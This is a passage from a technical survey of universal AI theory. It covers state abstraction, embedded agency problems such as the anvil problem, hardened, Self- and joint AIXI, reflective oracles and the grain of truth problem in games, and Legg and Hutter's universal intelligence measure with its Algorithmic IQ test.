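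The network used a form of Q-learning, and its training, like the value-based cost, rewarded features that help predict future reward. Four frames do not generally make a game Markov, but Hutter suggested in 2014 that his theorems may explain why algorithms for Markov processes often work outside them. Majeed and Hutter's convergence proof supports this for Q-learning with a table of values. The proof does not cover neural networks, with which Q-learning can fail to converge even in Markov processes.

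### Finding a good map

The rounding map behind the bound on states shows that small maps exist, but it doesn't help a learner, because constructing it requires Q\*, and an agent that knew Q\* could act optimally without a map. The agent still has to recognise a suitable map from experience. It cannot do this by checking whether a map is consistent with itself, because even a map with a single state leads to a Markov process whose equations have an exact solution.

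Hutter suggested comparing each map with finer ones. If splitting the states further changes neither the optimal values nor the policy, the coarser map is preferable. With unlimited data, an exhaustive search of this kind finds the smallest exact map, whether or not it is Markov, provided that the set of maps contains an exact one and allows any two maps to be combined. Real data are limited, so the agent would need a statistical test for whether two estimated policies are similar enough, and a way to explore that works for all the candidate maps.

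Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues had already developed algorithms that choose among maps. If at least one map in the set is Markov, the algorithms' regret over n steps is guaranteed to grow no faster than roughly n^(2/3), or √n in later versions. Hutter thought that most of the proofs would still work without a Markov map, but those proofs concern average reward, whereas his theorems concern discounted reward. The proofs also treat repeated visits to a state as independent samples, which is valid only in the Markov case. In 2014 no algorithm could learn a non-Markov map with a guarantee on its regret or on the amount of experience it needed. The later results on Q-learning do not fill this gap, because they assume that a suitable map is given.

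## What changes when the agent is part of its world?

The theory so far places the agent outside its environment, whether the agent keeps its whole history or compresses it into states. A real agent runs on hardware that can overheat, lose power or receive new software, but none of the hypotheses AIXI considers includes the computation that chooses AIXI's actions. Critics call this dualistic, after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the body.

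*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and affects the game only through the controller. An embedded agent has no such clear boundary. It is smaller than its world, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

### The anvil problem

In the standard example, AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI can represent the end of its percepts, because some of its hypotheses stop producing them. But it cannot represent the reason, which is that the anvil would destroy the machine that computes its actions. It would have to learn from experience that this particular computer matters, and the most direct way to learn that would be to destroy the computer.

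Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not damage itself, because people believed in an immaterial soul for thousands of years and mostly functioned well. But most people feel pain, and those who don't often injure themselves badly. Designers could give AIXI low rewards when its body is damaged, which would deter it from harming itself before it understood the danger.

Fox's article *Anvil Problem* mentions another remedy, which is to define more carefully what AIXI does after actions it would not have chosen (its off-policy behaviour). Wyeth (2025), who developed the resulting agent with Hutter, calls it hardened AIXI in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*.

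Suppose a robot is cleaning up a nuclear site, and radiation in one room sometimes changes its command "left" to "right", which sends the robot into a hole. Ordinary AIXI treats the recorded "right" as its own choice, so it learns that turning right is harmful and returns to the room planning to turn left. Hardened AIXI ignores the record of its actions and calculates from its percepts that it would have chosen "left". Its camera shows a turn to the right, so it learns that "left" is unreliable in this room and can stay away.

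Engineers could use this to teach the agent about its hardware by tampering with its computer in harmless ways before giving it control of anything dangerous. The agent would learn that physical interference changes what its body does, and could infer that an anvil would interfere permanently. Wyeth proved that hardened AIXI deals with computable interference as well as AIXI would if the interference were one of the environment's rules. The step from harmless tampering to a fatal anvil is plausible, but the argument for it is informal. Wyeth could not determine how an approximation of hardened AIXI would behave as it got more computing power. The approximation might mistake its own earlier, poorer choices for interference.

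### Stating the problem

Solomonoff's theory specifies which worlds are possible, how much weight each one has and how to score a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked for the same three things for an agent that its own world computes. They call this problem naturalized induction. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explains why Solomonoff's answers do not carry over:

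- The possible worlds should be those that contain the agent's algorithm, but nobody has a precise definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm.
- A simplicity prior over such worlds is hard to define without first settling what the worlds are.
- An embedded agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and the world can change the agent. It is unclear how a score should treat any of this.

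Limiting the predictor's computing time does not help. Suppose the predictor considers only worlds that take at most t steps per turn. Running many such worlds takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains it also takes more than t steps. The predictor therefore gives probability 0 to every world in which it exists, but an embedded agent has to reason about such worlds even though it cannot simulate them.

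Demski and Garrabrant point out that some guarantees hold even when the true world is not among the hypotheses. The log loss of a Bayes mixture still exceeds that of each hypothesis by at most a constant. But the mixture's weights may oscillate forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be arbitrarily bad. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses.

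Soares illustrates the problem of action with the Heating Up game. An agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very long calculation that opens the box and yields all ten. The prizes are destroyed if a thermometer detects that the agent's computer is too hot. The result depends on both the agent's action and how the agent computes it, so no environment in Hutter's sense describes the game. Wyeth finds the example unconvincing because an approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations it runs would learn from experience which of them produce heat. His reply works if the designers treat the choice of a calculation as one of the agent's actions.

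### Five dollars or ten

A complete model of a world that contains the agent also determines what the agent will do. This makes it hard to say what would happen if the agent did something else. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns probability 0 to taking the $10. The expected gain from taking the $10 is then undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by that probability.

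Reasoning by proof can make matters worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and the rules of the game. The agent takes the $10 by default, but takes the $5 if it finds a proof that taking the $5 is better. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
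3. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also causes the Löbian obstacle, it follows that S has a proof.

With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking does not correct the error.

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns the consequences from experience. But a random action can have different consequences from a deliberate one. Suppose an employer can read the code of an agent applying to be a security guard. The employer may overlook a rare random theft, but would never hire an agent that steals on purpose. The agent would then wrongly conclude from its random thefts that it could adopt a policy of stealing and still be hired.

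### The agent as a piece of the world

Orseau and Ring (2012) propose the most radical repair in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They first let the environment store and modify the agent's code and memory, while a separate, unlimited computer still runs the code. Even then, no agent can match every other agent in every environment, because for each agent there is an environment that recognises its code and gives it a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1.

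In their final model, the environment also runs the agent. One can picture the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. If πₜ is the content of that tape at time t, the value of a sequence of contents is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

where ρ gives the probabilities of what the world does to the tape, u is the utility and γₜ is the weight of time t. The best agent is the initial string π₁ of at most l bits with the highest value. The formula has no separate actions or percepts, and it needs no limit on the agent's computing time, because the world determines how much computing the agent can do.

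Orseau and Ring give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. A 5 × 5 square has about 34 million possible initial states, and the best is the one whose heart survives longest on average. It might learn to detect and dodge gliders. But if a fixed arrangement of cells could block every glider, that arrangement would be best even though it would learn nothing.

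The definition thus covers every problem of embeddedness but gives little guidance on how an agent should think. Orseau and Ring count it as an advantage that the formula avoids the puzzles of self-reference, since it selects whichever string does best, however that string handles them. But someone has to supply ρ, and Soares objects that ρ must already contain our beliefs about the world, so the model does not explain how to form them. Demski and Garrabrant add that the model requires a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside. This moves the dualism from the agent to its designer. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

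### Self-AIXI

A more modest repair keeps actions and percepts but has the agent predict both. AIXI predicts only percepts and plans its own future actions by comparing all possibilities. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced this planning with learning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one Bayes mixture over environments and another over policies, and it uses the second to predict its own behaviour. After history h, it takes the action a with the highest value of

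Q(h, a) = Σ{π} ω(π | h) · Σ{ν} w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν; h, a)

where ω and w are the current weights of the policies π and environments ν. The last factor is the expected reward in ν if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Self-AIXI therefore optimises only its next action. Each choice becomes new data for the mixture over policies, so its predictions of its own behaviour improve along with the behaviour. Game-playing systems such as MuZero do something similar when they train a network to predict the moves that their search has found.

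Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's, given two strong assumptions. The first is that the mixture over policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The second limits how much the agent can misjudge situations that its own choices do not lead to, and they expect it to hold except in exotic cases. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

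Wyeth criticises the proof because the paper gives no example of a suitable class of policies, and because the second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. In his example of how the condition can fail, an agent on an island can stay or jump into the water, where it can choose to swim to a better island or to drown. Staying has a value of 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, which has a value of 1. If Self-AIXI assigns only a 40% probability to swimming once it is in the water, jumping has an expected value of 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

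An agent that trusted its own plans would avoid this mistake, but it could not account for the possibility that radiation might later change its actions. Self-AIXI can in principle, because it predicts its own future behaviour. However, it learns about its policy and its environment separately, so it never treats its own actions as evidence about the world, even though both may have a shared cause.

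### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to connect the two is to use one universal distribution over the whole history of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this agent, joint AIXI, in 2025. Joint AIXI predicts the next percept by conditioning the universal prior on the history and the latest action, then plans ahead as AIXI does.

This small change affects the weights of the hypotheses. In AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting percepts well. In joint AIXI, it also gains weight by predicting actions well, and this applies even to an action that the agent is only considering. Suppose that a robot can inspect itself or carry on working. It has two hypotheses with equal weights, and each also describes how often a robot of this kind inspects itself:

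| | "The robot is sound" | "The robot is faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of inspecting | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward after inspecting | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward after carrying on | 0.8 | 0 |

Inspecting adds 0.1 to the reward whether the agent is sound or faulty. AIXI keeps the weights equal and values inspecting at 0.5 and carrying on at 0.4, so it inspects. Joint AIXI first updates the weights on each action it considers. If it inspects, the probability that it is sound falls to 0.2, and the expected reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If it carries on, that probability rises to 0.8, and the expected reward is 0.64. It therefore carries on, although inspecting would be better in both cases.

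AIXI follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. Joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory, which also counts what the action is evidence of. Counting that evidence looks like a mistake in the robot's case. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defends evidential reasoning for agents that meet copies of themselves, because an agent's choice is good evidence of what its copy will do.

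### Can joint AIXI learn its environment?

Joint AIXI is not computable, so its actions may not fit any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore studied the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Their test environment has no observations and two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action.

The history then has the same form as the sequences in which every even bit copies the bit before it, and M can fail on those because it leaks probability. For some action sequences, the product of the probabilities that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the correct rewards tends to 0. Under AIXI's mixture, this product always stays above a fixed positive number, because a short program copies its input. Joint AIXI's total log loss can therefore grow without limit in an environment where AIXI's stays bounded. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the reverse also happens,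 since evidence from actions should sometimes help prediction.

No one knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. The best policy in this environment is to choose 1 forever, which produces a computable history, and M learns every computable history. The failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions.

Normalising the universal distribution removes the failure for every deterministic environment. If the interaction never ends, the predicted probability of the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever the actions are. This follows from the theorem on selected bits, with the percepts as the predictable part of the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably does not extend to random environments, but the question is open.

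The result also covers only the actions the agent takes, so the agent may still be wrong about better ones. Wyeth and Hutter would like a guarantee that joint AIXI learns fast in all of AIXI's environments, including random ones, when it picks its own actions. Without such a guarantee, they think the technical difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs.

In an aside, they mention a compromise that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by dropping its probabilities for actions, and then mixes these environments with weights that depend only on the percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's do. By the usual bound on log loss, it therefore learns the copying environment on every sequence of actions. In the robot example, an agent using this mixture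 would inspect, because merely considering an action does not change the weights.

### An agent among its own hypotheses

Joint AIXI runs into trouble because the agent is more powerful than anything in its hypotheses. In July 2025, Wyeth proposed removing this mismatch with a reflective oracle, which lets the hypotheses include the agent itself. His self-reflective AIXI has one joint distribution, like joint AIXI, and optimises only its next action, like Self-AIXI. If the true environment is also among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities on the histories it produces, even in random environments.

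The distribution gives every finite history a positive probability, so the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem cannot occur. As the agent learns to predict itself, for instance after reading its own code, the probability of an action may still come very close to 0, and Wyeth leaves open what happens then.

The agent also needs no special fix for the irradiated room, because it predicts its later actions instead of assuming that it will control them. Wyeth shows that if interference always leaves every action some fixed chance of occurring, the agent's estimates of each action's value converge to the correct values, which include the effects of future interference.

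The choice between separate and joint distributions matters less with a reflective oracle, because each distribution gives every history at least a constant fraction of the probability the other gives it. Self-AIXI can then learn that its actions and its world are connected, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they are not.

Wyeth also tried to prove that the agent is nearly optimal in a deterministic environment if it starts out almost certain of that environment and of its own policy. He later found a gap in the proof, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't expect to take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Even a correct version would leave out computational limits, since the agent has unlimited computing power and therefore no use for a calculator or a notepad. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to solve that part of the problem directly.

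### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) instead treats the agent as a computation that the physical universe may or may not be running. Each hypothesis covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the world runs, so the agent can locate itself in the world without fixed channels for actions and percepts.

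Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. Such a set can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, so the agent does not need a complete model of a world larger than itself. The sets are also essential to the bridge transform. An ordinary Bayesian is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, so the question of whether the universe is computing 2 + 2 has no useful answer for it. The question becomes meaningful only if the agent treats the result as unknown.

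The theory implies that the agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. This is called the monotonicity principle, and it is awkward because people do have such preferences, such as wanting a painful experience not to happen. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and said every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered the theory her best guess about naturalized induction. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) develops a version without the principle.

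## Can universal agents predict one another?

The grain of truth problem, which Hutter ranked first in importance in 2009, arises when two AIXIs play a game. Neither is computable, so neither appears among the other's hypotheses.

Adding the missing opponent to the hypotheses doesn't help. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, if agent A adds B's strategy, A's predictions change, and its best strategy may change too. B then has to add A's new strategy, which may change B's best strategy, and so on. A solution requires a class of strategies that contains the best strategies of agents who consider exactly that class. Hutter asked whether any interesting class has this property, whether two AIXIs would learn to play optimally against each other, and whether AIXIs do well in games in general.

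### What a grain of truth would secure

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players can learn their way to such an equilibrium under four conditions:

- The players repeat the same game forever and see all earlier actions.
- Each player knows their own payoffs, though not necessarily those of the others.
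- Each player has separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy and maximises expected discounted payoff given those beliefs.
- The beliefs contain a grain of truth, for example because they give positive weight to the strategies that the opponents actually use.

Then, for every ε > 0, with probability one there is a time after which the players behave almost exactly as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium. The fourth condition makes their predictions converge to the truth, so a player's best response to its beliefs becomes nearly a best response to its real opponents.

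That condition is easy to satisfy only for small classes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. One small class contains the strategy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for each t, and one strategy that never defects first. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the best response is also in the class. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, a player who has defected may return to cooperation in the hope that the opponent is playing it. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, so the class no longer contains its own best responses.

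### How a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each player could calculate the other's choice with certainty. Player 1 would copy player 2's choice and player 2 would do the opposite of player 1's, which cannot both happen.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to remove this kind of contradiction. A program can query the oracle about whether a program T, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

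To choose between heads and tails, a player asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2

where V is the expected payoff. This is above 1/2 exactly when heads is the better choice. For player 1 it equals the probability that player 2 shows heads, and for player 2 it equals the probability that player 1 shows tails. Each player shows heads if the oracle answers that the probability is above 1/2.

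| Probability that player 2 shows heads | Player 1 then shows | Player 2 then shows | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | heads | tails | No |
| Below 1/2 | tails | heads | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | either, at random | either, at random | Yes, if player 1 also shows heads half the time |

The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players choose at random with equal probability, which is the Nash equilibrium of the game. Randomization also prevents a contradiction when a program queries the oracle about its own action and then does the opposite, because the oracle answers yes half the time.

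A reflective oracle also handles programs that never produce an output. It assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs, and does so consistently for every program that queries it. Each program therefore defines a proper probability distribution, and nobody has to know which programs halt. A program can find any of these probabilities to within 1/1,024 in ten queries by binary search, starting with p = 1/2 and then trying 1/4 or 3/4.

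Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. At stage k, their algorithm considers only the first k questions and rounds the oracle's answer probabilities to multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the programs those questions are about for k steps, rejects any table of answers that these runs contradict, and tries to extend the tables that remain. If no extension works, it goes back and tries another table. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the algorithm eventually stops revising any given answer, though nobody can tell when.

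### The solution and its assumptions

Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments that a program with the oracle can compute. This class contains a universal Bayes mixture over its own members, completed by the oracle. A program with the oracle can also compute an optimal policy for every environment in the class. If two actions have equal value, the oracle breaks the tie at random. A Bayesian agent can therefore be among the hypotheses of an equally powerful agent, and the usual bound on log loss applies again.

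Good predictions do not guarantee good play, however. Leike and colleagues gave two Bayesian agents dogmatic priors, under which each expects a reward of 0 forever if it departs from a fixed policy. Neither agent knows that it is playing matching pennies. Agent 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and agent 2 always shows heads, so agent 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and agent 2 wins one third. Either agent could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but neither tries because each expects to get nothing if it changes its play.

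Thompson sampling avoids this trap because it keeps exploring. The theorem for unknown games rests on these assumptions:

- The sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite, computable sum.
- The game is computable. It need not repeat, and it may hide the players' actions from one another.
- All players use the same reflective oracle.
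- Each player uses Thompson sampling over the whole class of environments, or another oracle-computable policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean.

Then, for every ε > 0, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of the best response to the others tends to 1. The players need not know the rules, or even that other players exist. With the right oracle, their strategies are limit computable. But the players may remain wrong about situations that never arise, so they may respond poorly if they do.

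Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which the players know the game and are purely Bayesian. The 2016 paper never constructed the class of strategies this case requires, though it treated the case as an immediate consequence of its result. Wyeth and colleagues built a mixture of the strategies in such a class that itself belongs to the class. For each strategy in the class, the mixture gives any sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. If every player uses this mixture as their belief about each opponent, and all players share an oracle, Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion follows for every computable repeated game. The players don't need to explore artificially or to know that their opponents are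 Bayesian.

The new paper also tightens the result on Thompson sampling. Its proof requires prior weights that sum to one and that the agent can compute to any accuracy. The usual weights 2^(−K) sum to less than one, so an agent that draws an environment at random would sometimes fail to select one. The same methods provide the class of policies that the proof about Self-AIXI lacked.

### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

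Several theorems had suggested that no rich class could contain a grain of truth. John Nachbar showed that four reasonable-looking conditions on a class of strategies conflict. The oracle's class avoids this conflict because it violates one of the conditions, purity. Purity requires that, for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contain a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the randomised one gives at least some fixed probability. One randomised strategy in the oracle's class queries the oracle at step t for what the tth program on a list would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some program on that list, so at some step it takes an action that this randomised strategy would never take.

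Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that if someone adds a small random real number to each payoff in matching pennies, rational players almost never find heads and tails exactly equal in value, so they don't randomise. Deterministic players cannot both predict each other and play well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the two values are exactly equal. This reply is valid, but it shows how much the theorem depends on the oracle, because nothing in ordinary learning would tune beliefs so finely.

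### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem for agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Like joint AIXI, such an agent has one mixture over "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent is also among its own hypotheses, which joint AIXI is not.

Because of this joint mixture, an agent's own choice can be evidence about other agents. Suppose that two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, and that each runs either program A, which cooperates, or program B, which defects. One agent's prior is as follows:

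| | The other runs A | The other runs B |
|---|---|---|
| This agent runs A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| This agent runs B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, it infers that it runs A and that the other agent cooperates with probability 0.8, so it expects a payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it defects, it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it cooperates. An agent that ignores this evidence gives the other agent a 50% chance of cooperating in either case. It expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects. With these payoffs, cooperation is better only if the agent is more than 75% sure that the other will make the same choice.

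The link between the agents also affects prediction. If both run A, the joint prior limits the total log loss to 1.32 bits, compared with 2 bits for separate beliefs about the two agents. If they run different programs, the limit is 3.32 bits for the joint prior and still 2 bits for separate beliefs. Averaged over universes drawn from the agent's own prior, the joint mixture never does worse than separate beliefs.

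Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal prior on its own favours similar agents, because a universe whose agents share code has a shorter description. They proved that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries information about its environment. But this does not show that the link is strong enough for cooperation, which in the example requires more than 75%.

Nash equilibrium assumes that the other players' strategies stay the same when one player considers a change, so it cannot describe these agents. Meulemans and colleagues propose two replacements. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents respond to the true similarities between them. The table compares what the two kinds of Bayesian agents approximately converge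 to when they have a grain of truth.

| Game | Agents that predict only percepts | Agents that also predict their own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, with all actions visible | Nash equilibrium | Subjective embedded equilibrium, or embedded equilibrium under further conditions |
| General | Subjective correlated equilibrium | Subjective correlated embedded equilibrium |

"Correlated" means that the players' private histories may contain related information. The subjective results are weaker because an agent that always cooperates never sees what would have happened if it had defected. It may wrongly believe that the other player would have defected too, and its experience may never correct that belief.

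To secure the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to whole universes. As an alternative, they construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that programs among its own hypotheses can use, and prove that such a predictor exists.

### Does this count as a solution?

The answer to Hutter's first question is yes. There is a class that contains all computable strategies and the Bayes-optimal strategies of agents who consider that class. The answer to his second question is mixed. The original AIXI still lacks a grain of truth when it meets another AIXI. Its counterpart with an oracle learns to play an approximate equilibrium in known repeated games. In unknown games, a bad prior can prevent this, and the proof of convergence requires a different agent. The third question remains largely open, because agents can reach an equilibrium and still do poorly.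 For example, permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

The strategies are also far from usable, because they are only limit computable and the theorems give no rate of convergence. Hutter also asked about agents with limits on program length and computing time, which these results do not cover.

The need for a shared oracle is a more basic limitation, because there are many reflective oracles and they can give different answers. Suppose two drivers are safe only if they choose the same side of the road. One oracle can consistently answer that both drive on the left, and another that both drive on the right. Drivers who consult different oracles may collide, even though each has reasoned correctly about an opponent with the same oracle. If they met repeatedly, each would soon learn a pattern as simple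 as "always left". But in general, a strategy that uses one oracle may lie outside the class defined by another, in which case the grain-of-truth condition fails.

The oracle thus settles in advance some of what the players were supposed to learn about each other. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify for people in general, but find it more plausible for members of a common culture, the parts of a single mind, or an agent that predicts itself. This is hardly the satisfactory solution that Hutter thought worth a Nobel prize or a Turing award, but it refutes the suspicion that no rich class could work. Wyeth and colleagues leave open how special reflective oracles are among the possible solutions. They also ask whether any non-computable strategies are available with every reflective oracle. Players could use such strategies without first agreeing on an oracle.

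## Can intelligence be measured across all environments?

Most of the theorems so far describe ideal agents after an unlimited time. Comparing two imperfect agents requires a score for each. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed the definitions of psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned it into a formula for the score of a policy π:

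Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits. The cap on total reward makes discounting unnecessary, because each environment determines how quickly its rewards shrink.

Legg and Hutter defend the weights by comparing them to a typical IQ test question, in which the test taker must continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields the first four numbers, and its next value is 58. Only 10 is marked correct, so the question rewards a preference for simple rules. Weighting environments by 2^(−K) also rewards this preference, on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of measuring decisions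 in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

The weights reflect complexity and not difficulty. An environment with intricate observations is easy if it pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### A score with three environments

Suppose that only three environments exist. In the first, action A gives a reward of 2^(−k) at step k, and action B gives none. In the second, the agent receives 2^(−k) whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the third, the agent is at a playground slide. Resting at the bottom (A) gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing (B) gives none, but at the next step the agent slides down, whatever it does, and receives 2^(−k). The second and third environments come from Legg and Hutter's paper.

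One agent always chooses A, and the other alternates between A and B, starting with A.

| Environment | Value of "always A" | Value of "alternate" | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 1 | 0.667 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Change | 0 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Slide | 0.063 | 0.198 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Score on machine 1 | 0.254 | 0.242 | | |
| Score on machine 2 | 0.129 | 0.221 | | |

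"Always A" scores higher on machine 1 and "alternate" scores higher on machine 2, although the machines differ by only one bit on each of two environments. Leike and Hutter proved that the scores become almost arbitrary when the differences are larger. Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple.

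On Legg and Hutter's measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it benefits from regularities in many environments. AIXI scores highest, but this is not independent evidence of its intelligence, because Hutter had derived the measure from AIXI's equations. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank, and thought people might not be far above some learning algorithms.

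### From a definition to a test

The formula cannot serve as a test as it stands, because K is incomputable, there are infinitely many environments, and some of their programs never finish a step. In 2009 Hutter therefore ranked the problem of finding a version with bounded resources third in importance among his 28 problems, and experiments with such a version fifth.

For the bounded version, he suggested a complexity measure that also counts running time, such as Levin's Kt:

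Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) : p outputs x }

where t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives x a Kt of at most 30 bits. Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time that Levin search needs to find x, so it measures how hard x is to discover. For the experiments, Hutter wanted to know whether the scores would correlate with people's IQ, and whether they would rank algorithms for narrower tasks, such as classification, in the same order as the usual tests.

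### The Algorithmic IQ test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated programs at random, used each one as an environment and averaged the agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the average gives them more weight without the need to compute each environment's complexity.

Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction that produces random values. In each cycle the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and an observation. For example, a program with one "read" and two "write" symbols copies the action into both the reward and the observation. If the possible actions are the numbers 0 to 4, the corresponding rewards are −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, and about 90% of programs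 stay within this limit. It also runs each program again with the signs of the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 steps per program, the ranking from worst to best was:

1. random actions
2. Freq, which usually takes the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations
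3. basic Q-learning
4. Q(λ), a more advanced form of Q-learning
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation of AIXI based on context trees.

They had expected this order. Shorter trials lowered the scores, and MC-AIXI-CTW lost its lead because its complex model learned slowly. More planning consistently raised its score, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping once its context trees were eight bits deep.

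The ranking held under small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols. However, Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine, and many of its environments are trivial. Almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five were not very interesting. Legg and Veness often found programs of 30 symbols incomprehensible.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated the experiment. The simpler agents' scores matched the original ones, but those of MC-AIXI-CTW did not. Contrary to the first report, changing the number of actions also affected the results. Vadinský found the test reliable overall, but warned that it depends on the machine and its settings and may not be complex enough to separate agents clearly. He still judged it the most suitable practical test available in his survey *An Overview of Approaches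 Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018).

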